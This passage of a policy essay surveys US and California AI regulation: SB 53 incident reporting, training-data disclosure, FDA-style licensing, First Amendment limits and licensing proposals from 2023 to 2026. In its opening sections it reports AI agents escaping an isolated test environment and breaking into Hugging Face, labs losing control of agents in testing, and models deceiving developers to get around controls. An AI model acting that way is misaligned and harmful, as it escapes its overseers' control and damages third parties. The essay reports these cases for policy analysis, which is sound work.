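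Incident reporting has worked less well. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the legal definition of an incident, which is identical in California, New York and Illinois. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and only if the episode demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They considered this last condition the hardest to meet.

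California officials reached the same conclusion. At an August hearing, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The public knows about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to announce it. OpenAI also let outside researchers investigate, on the condition that they not examine how well its safeguards had worked. Even a mandatory report would not have added much, because the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, according to Arnold and Llerena.

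California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes on its first page, not SB 53, and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how strictly it controlled its experiments. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports on the episode (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

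If the complaint is right about those numbers, the state learned the larger one by investigating, which counts against SB 53 as a way to tell regulators what is normal. Singer and colleagues support the law's approach and also want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Publicity has nevertheless led to political action. In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September Governor Newsom ordered a panel of experts to consider a shutoff mechanism and independent audits, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. In both cases, an attack that the law did not require anyone to report prompted the move.

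### Three fallacies about disclosing training data

Shen and colleagues studied a narrower duty, the disclosure of training data under the EU AI Act and California's AB 2013. They argue that policymakers accept three fallacies, each of which hides a gap.

The first is a gap between a law's purpose and the facts it requires developers to disclose. AB 2013 makes a developer state whether its data include copyrighted or personal material. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on a particular book needs a way to search the data for it, which neither law requires. SB 53's definition of an incident has much the same fault, because lawmakers wanted early warning but mostly required reports of harm already done.

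The second gap is between what the law requires and how well it is enforced. Advocates often compare AI disclosures to nutrition labels, so Shen and colleagues looked at how the United States enforces its rules on nutrition labels. In 1994, the FDA sampled products at random and found that 48 percent had inaccurate labels for vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. An AI regulator would have fewer experts and a harder job, since nobody can reliably tell from a finished model what data it was trained on.

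The third gap is between disclosure and any change in conduct. If every good model learned from copyrighted text, a customer who objects has no good alternative. Companies may also comply in ways that defeat the purpose. After US law required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because listing it carried less legal risk than leaving it out. AI developers could similarly list thousands of data sources without indicating which ones mattered.

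Outsiders with access to a released model can repeat some of the tests in its safety report and catch a wrong result, which they cannot do with a data summary. They also cannot repeat the tests on a model that the developer uses only internally.

### Who sets the exam?

Critics object that SB 53 lets developers set their own standards and then judge whether they have met them. Defenders usually reply that the law punishes developers for making false statements and breaking their promises.

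This reply covers a developer that reports tests it never ran or leaves out a safeguard it promised, but not one that honestly describes a low standard. The California State Assembly analysis notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards and asks companies only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher for the Midas Project, reports that Anthropic published a separate framework for legal compliance shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher judges it much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped the voluntary policy's central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds.

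Stricter self-imposed rules also have a drawback. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a finding of danger would have forced a slowdown while competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments, but the pressure works directly against the first route, in which the author learns from the study. SB 53's internal-use summaries create a milder version of the problem, because they cover "any assessment" the developer makes, and a developer that assesses less has less to send. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom Gallagher cites on the other side, regards the absence of prescribed standards as arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to set good ones.

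California can punish even a deliberate lie only if someone discovers it. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed which employees qualify. The law also excuses false statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which may protect a company whose tests were too weak to reveal the danger. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for OpenAI, whose valuation Gallagher puts at $730 billion. A court order to change its practices, which California is now seeking under older laws, is probably a more serious threat to a company of that size than the fine.

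## What makes a rule a licence

Unlike SB 53, a licence requires the developer to wait for an official's permission. Many ordinary permits work this way, but people who call for "an FDA for AI" usually mean something narrower.

A licence here means what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, in which a regulator has the power to require tests before a further step, such as a sale, and the power to refuse that step because of the results. Either power can exist alone. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report certain test results to the government, but gave no official a veto based on them. A city that gives a street-trading permit to anyone who pays a fee and fills in a form controls entry without testing anything. Even the FDA works differently outside medicine. Carpenter (2024) notes in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that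 the FDA regulates food mostly through inspections, and that food companies generally need no approval for a new product.

That essay, an early draft, limited the definition to tests done before a product is marketed. The version Carpenter later published with Ezell refers to any "subsequent activities", so it can also cover a requirement for approval before training.

### Driving tests, building permits and aircraft

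A driving licence comes close to the definition, since the state tests learners and refuses those who fail. But the examiner tests a person, and the licence then covers cars and journeys the examiner never sees. Similarly, an agency that licensed AI developers would judge whether Larch, the fictional developer from earlier sections, was competent, and would then trust it with models it had not yet built.

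A building permit is a licence because the owner may not start building without it. To grant one, an official compares the plans with a building code, and the owner doesn't have to build and test a trial house first. The official can rely on plans because engineers already know what load a given beam will carry. Nobody can predict a new model's abilities from its training plan with similar confidence.

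Aircraft certification fits the definition almost as well as drug approval does. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the United States could restrict dangerous AI, describes two approvals by the Federal Aviation Administration. A type certificate covers the design of the aircraft and all its parts, and a production certificate allows the manufacturer to build duplicates. The manufacturer must support the design with ground and flight tests. An AI agency would have little use for the production certificate, because copies of a model are exact, but it would need a rule for altered copies.

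Medical devices that resemble older ones are the hardest case to classify. The riskiest and most innovative devices, known as Class III, need full premarket approval based on laboratory and clinical evidence. Most devices of moderate risk take a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This is still approval regulation, because the FDA can refuse, but it is a weaker form, because the maker often needs no new clinical trial.

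AI developers would probably ask for something similar, because they release models in families. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility that a model with nearly the same architecture and data as an existing one would not count as new. A chain of small changes could then lead to a model very unlike the one the agency tested.

### A new drug's path

A company first tests a new molecule in the laboratory and on animals, then applies to the FDA to study it in people as an "investigational new drug". The first control in the process is a 30-day waiting period, after which human trials may begin unless the agency objects.

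In Phase I, researchers look for basic toxicity, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. They then test safety and effectiveness in up to several hundred patients in Phase II and often in thousands in Phase III. The FDA follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail, and can halt a trial that looks dangerous.

The company then submits a new drug application, an enormous file containing the trial results, manufacturing data and a proposed label. FDA staff, who are partly funded by user fees, decide whether this evidence justifies putting the drug on sale. If it doesn't, the company can run more trials or give up. In some fields the agency accepts a substitute measure, such as tumor growth instead of survival, which is less important but can be assessed earlier. The label is based on the required trials and states the approved uses, although doctors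 may prescribe the drug for others.

After approving a drug, the FDA can still order further trials, inspect factories, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market. But companies are slower to meet their obligations then. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 follow-up studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. Much of the delay is probably because companies no longer need the agency's permission once their drug is on sale.

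### How the power to refuse shapes earlier work

Carpenter and Ezell argue that the main burden of an approval requirement comes from the experiments before the decision, not the decision itself. The FDA usually wants stronger evidence than a company would need to satisfy itself, so the company tests more than it otherwise would and follows the agency's preferred methods. When researchers choose how many patients to enroll or which side effects to record, they already have to think about what a reviewer will ask years later.

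Most drug companies also expect to apply again. Patents make new drugs more profitable than old ones, so even a rich company depends on future approvals. A good reputation with the agency can improve the company's chances and shorten the wait.

An AI gate could influence training in the same way. If Larch knew that an agency would ask in April how well its model finds security holes, it might build the tests months earlier, keep better records and leave some hacking material out of the training data. SB 53 gives it less reason to do so, because no official will reject a report for having too little detail.

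But a company that fears refusal also has a reason to hide bad results. Drug trials are hard to conceal because hospitals and research funders know about them, yet many important trials go unreported. Larch could run a test on its own computers and delete a damaging result. A rule requiring permission before an AI release would therefore need to make companies register tests before they start, or have officials run their own.

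### What an AI gate could attach to

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in 2023 that a new agency should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The AI Now Institute quotes this alongside a proposal by Markus Anderljung and colleagues to require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially to develop one. These proposals would stop Larch at different points, and a check at each point would miss different problems.

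| The gate applies to | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Careless companies, including those that use their models only internally | A dangerous model from a competent company |
| The training run | Models that thieves might steal or that the developer never means to release | Small training runs, later modifications and abilities nobody predicted |
| The finished model | Dangerous abilities that tests reveal before release | Theft or internal use before approval, and changes made afterwards |
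| Each use | Failures in a particular task, such as a wrong diagnosis | Criminals, who will not apply, and general-purpose access with no stated task |

If a rule requires permission before training, the agency would have no test results for the model, because it wouldn't exist yet. The agency could demand results from smaller or earlier models, but otherwise it would be reviewing plans, as with a building permit. The advantage of regulating at this stage is that large training runs are hard to hide. Carpenter and Ezell note that the companies supplying the computing power may be able to detect an unreported run, and they mention licensing large data centers as another option.

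Requiring permission to release a finished model gives officials the best evidence. Mark and Scher distinguish publishing the model's weights from selling access through the developer's servers. An agency could approve server access provisionally and withdraw its approval if problems appeared. It could not do that with published weights, so it would need to be surer before the developer released them.

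Licensing each use makes tests easier to design, because the task is known. The FDA already does this for medical devices that contain AI. But a hospital that builds a diagnostic tool on Larch's model may lack the expertise to test it thoroughly, and Larch may withhold information about how the model works.

A law could also require approval at more than one stage. Mark and Scher point to nuclear power, where a developer needs a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. An AI law could require approval of a safety plan before training and of test results before release. This would cover more of the risk, but a backlog at either stage could delay a safe model.

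### Two problems under the First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, creates a problem for both kinds of regulation. Licensing a tool that produces text can be challenged as a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from speaking until an official agrees. A duty to publish can be challenged as compelled speech. The test a judge applies can decide the case.

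| Test | When judges apply it | What the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Classic prior restraint | Bans on particular publications | Proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm |
| Administrative prior restraint | Licensing of protected expression | Clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and the burden of justifying refusals |
| Strict scrutiny | Rules that depend on what speech says, including most compelled speech | A compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule |
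| Intermediate scrutiny | Rules that ignore content, and many rules on commercial speech | An important or substantial interest and a reasonably close fit |
| *Zauderer* review | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without undue burden |

### Licensing as a prior restraint

Judges would first have to decide whether a model is speech. The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, about an academic who needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal district court held in 1996 that source code, which programmers write and read, is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 but did not extend its ruling to object code, which only machines read. The decision does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

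Mark and Scher infer that the algorithms used to train a model are probably protected but its weights are not, because they are instructions to a machine. They think the model's output is probably protected as the user's speech. Listeners also have rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive propaganda written abroad.

If a court finds protected speech, an outright ban is the least likely rule to survive. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a district judge blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat the classification of AI research as secret like these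 attempts to block publication. Export rules already exempt widely disseminated software, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes this exemption as codifying First Amendment values.

Judges are more tolerant of licensing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a procedure for censoring films and set out the safeguards that a valid procedure would need. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it held that a city could require permits for large park events without those safeguards, because the permit rule did not depend on what anyone planned to say.

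Opponents of an AI licence want judges to see it as censorship. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that drug-style approval for "speech-generating tools" looks very much like an unconstitutional prior restraint. Mark and Scher, who favor restricting dangerous models, reply that safety tests target conduct, such as scheming or helping to build weapons, rather than opinions. They acknowledge that current models act almost entirely by producing text, and that training a model to pass a safety test can change what it says about unrelated subjects.

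Mark and Scher also concede that a rule against giving instructions for biological weapons might face strict scrutiny. To show that the government could still win, they cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, and it did not require proof that an attack was imminent. The analogy is loose because the case concerned help for named groups, while a model's release is open to everyone. Mark and Scher doubt that every judge would accept a more speculative danger, such as humans losing control of AI.

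A licence has better support in cases about what software does. Courts have upheld an indictment for exporting nuclear reactor simulation software, a requirement that sellers of trading programs register, and restrictions on code for making untraceable guns. In these cases, the government's interest in controlling what the software could do outweighed any speech it contained.

If judges treated models as protected speech and applied the *Freedman* safeguards, the burden of proof in FDA-style approval would shift to the government, which would have to justify any refusal and could not delay a decision instead of refusing. The approval requirement would then become close to a waiting period.

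### Publication as compelled speech

NEPA does not raise this problem, because federal agencies write its impact statements and the government has no First Amendment right to stay silent. Private developers have that right, and xAI is asserting it against AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data.

In March 2026 federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law while xAI's challenge continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the ruling. Bernal reasoned that the disclosures are commercial speech because they help customers compare models, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but that it had "a distinct possibility" of winning once the evidence was in. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit,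 the federal appeals court that covers California.

xAI set out its theory in a brief to the Supreme Court about an Oregon law on drug prices. In xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), its lawyers contend that commercial speech means only speech that proposes a sale, so that a company saying nothing is not engaged in it. If states could demand any information that interests buyers, they argue, a state could make Rolex explain its prices. The company also objects that AB 2013 would force it to give up trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, according to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. On the other side, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes AI companies as gatekeepers of information that people need both as consumers and as citizens.

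Until recently the state would have had the easier case. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" to mention that clients might still owe court costs. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) traces how judges have since narrowed this precedent. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices in crisis pregnancy centers because abortion is a controversial subject. Courts later struck down cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

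Two Ninth Circuit decisions bear more directly on AI impact statements. In 2024 the court blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handle topics like hate speech and misinformation, although it suggested that a state could require them to publish their existing policies. It also blocked a requirement that online services report on risks to children, because the law made them "opine on" potential harm. Companies had to give the reports on children only to the state's attorney general, on request, so keeping reports confidential may not save a requirement like this.

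Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, to connect each disclosure to the product, and to avoid imposing the government's view of a disputed issue. AB 2013 mostly follows this advice, but a full impact statement would have more trouble following it. Larch could state as fact how often its model found usable security holes in a test, but its estimate of the harm attackers would do and its comparison with the alternatives it rejected are opinions. The public would learn the most about whether the release was wise from those opinions.

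SB 53 is somewhere in between. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which resembles the disclosure of existing policies that the Ninth Circuit suggested a state may require. The reports it requires on catastrophic risk involve more judgment and seem easier to challenge in court.

### Drafting a gate that could survive in court

Mark and Scher advise Congress to write the *Freedman* safeguards into any licensing law from the start, in case judges decide that models are protected. They say the law should narrowly define the dangers that justify a refusal, and suggest using the companies' own safety frameworks as a template. A more precise definition is easier to defend as narrowly drawn, but more likely to miss a threat nobody anticipated.

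Congress would also have to create the power to license explicitly. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it settles an issue of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has clear authority to license frontier models.

They also recommend exempting the agency from normal rulemaking procedure, in which White House review can take up to 90 days before public comment and up to 90 days after it. Approval of a new information request can add more than 200 days. The exemptions would help the agency keep up with new models, but they are hard to reconcile with the demand for clear standards. If the agency changed a test without public comment and a developer's application failed under it a month later, the developer would have a good argument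 that the refusal was arbitrary.

Finally, the law should specify when a developer acquires a right to its licence, and the licence should lapse unless the developer renews it. This matters because a developer with a right to its licence might be entitled to a hearing before an agency revoked it. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a Georgia law that suspended uninsured drivers' licences after an accident unless they posted security, without first considering whether they might be at fault. The Court held that drivers were entitled to a hearing on that question before the suspension. But it has also let officials seize diseased food first and hear objections later, and Mark and Scher expect judges to let an agency act first when a model poses an immediate danger.

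## Proposals to license frontier AI since 2023

Since May 2023, developers, senators and think tanks have proposed various government checks on frontier models before release. The proposals differ on what needs permission, at what stage, who grants it, what test applies, and what a developer risks by going ahead without it. For Carpenter and Ezell, an approval gate requires both mandatory tests and a power to refuse permission because of the results. Some of the proposals that mention licences do not clearly meet that definition.

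### The Senate hearing of May 2023

Sam Altman called for AI licensing before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. Senator John Kennedy asked him which rules he would introduce, and Altman proposed three measures, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. A new agency would license work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Each model would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as one for whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Independent experts would audit compliance.

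Other senators asked Altman what the licence should cover. He said that a threshold based on training compute would be easiest, but he preferred one based on abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Small companies, open-source projects and individual researchers would face lighter rules. Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for when artificial general intelligence drew near, not for the models of 2023. The only penalty discussed was loss of the licence, which Senator Lindsey Graham described as being "taken out of business".

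Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, asked for a review like the FDA's before a model reaches the wider public. The developer would have to argue that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would check the argument. Under this test, unlike Altman's, a useful model with one dangerous ability might pass and a harmless model of little use might fail.

Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with disclosure and impact assessments for the riskiest, and said existing regulators could act sooner than a new one. Senator Chris Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and many of the necessary powers. When Graham asked whether AI tools should need a licence, Montgomery said some potentially should.

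Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, opposed licensing in a June 2023 essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that licensing keeps dangerous models from criminals only if nobody can train one without permission. But the necessary knowledge is widespread and the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling, so governments would have to police more and more computers around the world. They also expected licensing to leave the market to a few companies. If most software then relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect all of it. They preferred to strengthen defenses against attacks, whichever model the attacker used.

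Falling costs are mainly a problem for attempts to keep an ability out of circulation permanently. A licence for the most advanced models could still give defenders some time before cheaper equivalents appear. How much time depends on how far open-weight developers are behind the leading ones.

### A licence for the highest risks only

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) made the case for licensing in more detail. Its many contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although not all of them endorsed every claim.

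Their deployment licence resembles drug approval. A developer would need it to release a new frontier model widely, and would have to show that it had met a set of safety standards. The standards they suggest include:

- tests for dangerous capabilities and an assessment of how well people can control the model;
- scrutiny by outside experts;
- a protocol that links the results to the form of release, which may be no release at all;
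- new assessments if significant information emerges after release.

An authority could revoke the licence. Anderljung and colleagues also discuss fining and publicly naming developers that break the rules, but they take no position on which agency should have these powers.

They thought a second licence, for development, might be a useful complement. Developers often use a model internally and have paid testers try it before releasing it widely, so the line between development and deployment is blurred. To get this licence, a developer might have to secure its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before starting a new training run. US law already has similar rules for experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and for dangerous pathogens, whose handlers must register with the government and accept inspections.

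Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing justified only for the riskiest activities, where the evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation appear inadequate. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger, and they wanted governments to invest first in standards, tests and expert staff. They also accepted part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, that regulation can strengthen established companies. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 strengthens the evidence of possible large-scale harm. People still disagree about whether other kinds of regulation are inadequate, since supporters of disclosure laws think those laws can be improved.

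Licensing had other support at the time. Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, told the Senate that the country needed a licensing regime and guarantees of security before deployment. Anderljung and colleagues cite two polls, the earlier from January 2022, that found 52 and 70 percent support for having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance. But *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a design for approval regulation, found that nobody had previously described such regulation in detail and assessed whether it would work.

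### Licences for companies

In July 2023, Senators Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which would create a commission to license the largest online platforms. The commission could revoke a platform's licence for repeated and egregious illegal conduct.

At the May hearing Graham had compared AI tools to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence. But the bill addressed an older problem, the power of companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon over markets, personal data and their own users. Graham had told the hearing about a mother who complained to an app three times about her child being bullied, got no response, and could not sue after the child's suicide. The bill therefore required platforms above a certain size to hold a licence, which they could keep or lose depending on their conduct. A small developer with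 a dangerous model would not need a licence, and a licensed platform could release a new model without applying again.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the May hearing, announced their own framework for AI on September 8, 2023. It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The body could audit companies seeking a licence. To hold a licence, companies would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents.

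The framework does not say whether a company needs the licence before training or only before release, nor does it say that a bad test result would block a model. Larch, the fictional developer, could run a good testing program, learn from it that its model was dangerous, and still appear to meet the listed conditions, though the oversight body might read the duty to manage risk more strictly. The framework sets no fines, relying instead on enforcement by the oversight body and lawsuits by people who suffer harm. It would also require developers to disclose essential information about training data, accuracy and safety, so the two senators did not treat disclosure and licensing as alternatives.

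CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, said the government would first need to define the key elements of a licensing system. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, but no licensing bill followed that year.

### The 2024 framework and its four risks

Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a narrower plan on April 16, 2024, covering biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. King's office called it the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with extreme risks from future AI (Office of Senator King, 2024, *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks*).

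The text, which ETO AGORA reproduces as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, would require a developer to notify an oversight entity before training a frontier model, but not to get its permission. The developer would also have to build in safeguards against the four threats and protect the model from theft. Before release, the oversight entity would evaluate the model and decide whether to license it. The evaluation could consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against those threats. Licences would come in tiers, so the entity would have options between full approval and refusal.

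The short list of threats limits what officials can demand and gives developers a clearer idea of what to prepare for, but it omits the risk that people lose control of increasingly autonomous systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the plan in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) but asked the senators to add this risk. MIRI warned that such systems could cause a catastrophe even when their users mean well. Under the framework as written, an evaluator who found that a model deceived its developer could not refuse a licence for that reason alone.

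In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan turned the plan into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

### A duty to take part in testing

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create a testing program in the Department of Energy rather than the licence they had proposed earlier. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and would forbid anyone to deploy one without taking part in the program. Deployment includes publishing open weights. Violators would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

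The department would run classified tests, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and give the developer a formal report on the risks. But the bill would not let the department stop a deployment because of the results. It also doesn't require anyone to publish them, so it would not create a public impact statement.

The bill could still delay a release. Developers must hand over code, training data or model weights on request, and may not deploy if they ignore a request. The bill sets no deadline for completing the tests and does not explain what counts as taking part. An official could hold up a model by continuing to ask for material, as long as the program could be said to need it.

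The sponsors presented the program as a way to gather evidence. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing requirements. The Secretary would also have to develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, potentially including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

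Legisletter's tracking page for the bill, *S. 2938*, lists no action after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote, citing recent attacks by AI agents. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

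Other Senate efforts also failed to advance that month. Within about two weeks of Stan's report on the draft power to block unsafe models, bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then stopped an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). At a hearing on September 30, Hawley promised legislation to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). The testing program may have another route through Congress, because a much broader draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office contains sections with the same headings.

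### The calls of 2026

FDA-style approval came up again in spring 2026, when White House adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was considering an order that would require advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release. Castro replied in May with *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Castro regards AI models as information products, closer to publishing than to drugs, and expects three practical problems with requiring approval. Reviews would take too long, Castro argues, citing the five to nine years the Federal Aviation Administration needs for a new aircraft. Officials could delay a company's products for political reasons, and people could still download open-weight models from abroad.

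Castro does not object to government testing itself, but instead proposes more money for CAISI, voluntary partnerships with developers, and a serious effort to fix the insecure software that attackers already exploit. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Castro would rather protect the targets of attacks than restrict the models. Fixing software helps against every attacker, including those who use foreign models, but it does little about a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

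OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for a federal law, on June 2. Khan (2026), who analyzed it for the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that Altman met congressional leaders that week. The White House had just issued an executive order on frontier AI.

The blueprint would make a CAISI evaluation mandatory before the public release of the most capable models, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. CAISI's role would be to test the models and recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release, and would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. This requirement is weaker than a waiting period, because CAISI could not object even if it finished on time, and closer to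 an impact statement in which the government does much of the research. OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks, and calls for "enforceable consequences" for companies that break the rules, without naming any.

In 2023, Altman asked for an agency that could refuse or revoke a licence, and said it would be needed as AI grew more powerful. By June 2026, OpenAI saw early signs that AI was speeding up AI development, yet the company proposed an evaluator without a veto. Its blueprint says CAISI should be able to take on new responsibilities later, and warns against relying on a "single institutional gatekeeper".

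Third Way, a center-left think tank, proposed the veto that OpenAI had left out. Its August paper, *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), proposed that a model that fails a mandatory review should not reach the public. Either CAISI or an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the government, could do the review. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and any decision to block or release a model would be time-limited and as reversible as possible. Sexton criticized the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that also uses IVOs, because it never requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

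Sexton and Castro draw opposite lessons from political interference. Castro fears that a permission requirement would give politicians leverage over developers. Sexton replies that they already have it. In June 2026 the government used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company reported a way around its safeguards, and it never explained why it later lifted the restrictions. Sexton says the goal is to replace improvised decisions with a predictable process, not to give the government a "standing veto", which it already has in practice. Still, if CAISI were the reviewer, it would hold a formal veto. The Third Way plan would make the use of that power more orderly, but officials would probably also use it more often.

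### Which plans are approval gates

| Plan | What needs clearance | Who decides | Test | Penalty named | Approval gate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Work above a capability threshold, and each release | New agency | Dangerous-capability tests | Loss of licence | Yes |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Wide release, possibly training | Left open | Safety standards | Loss of licence, fines | Yes |
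| Graham and Warren, 2023 | Running a very large platform | New commission | The company's conduct | Loss of licence | Not for models |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | Developing advanced or high-risk models | Independent oversight body | Whether the company runs the required programs | No amount | Unclear |
| Romney, Reed, Moran and King, 2024 | Release | Oversight entity | Safeguards against four threats | Not specified | Yes |
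| Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Release | Energy Department | Taking part, whatever the results | At least $1 million a day | No |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Release | The developer, after a CAISI evaluation | None to pass | Not specified | No |
| Third Way, August 2026 | Release | CAISI or an IVO | Whether the model is safe to release | Not specified | Yes |

Four of the eight plans would require approval for models, but none sets the level of danger at which a model would fail. Larch, whose model is very good at finding security holes, could get a different result under each. Altman's examples of dangerous abilities did not include hacking, so the agency would have to add it to the tests. Under the 2024 framework, officials would have to decide whether the model's cyber safeguards were "sufficient". Anderljung and colleagues would base the decision on standards that experts had yet to write. Third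 Way's reviewer could let Larch supply the model to security teams first and postpone the decision on general release.

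## Voluntary review that works like a licence: the United States in 2026

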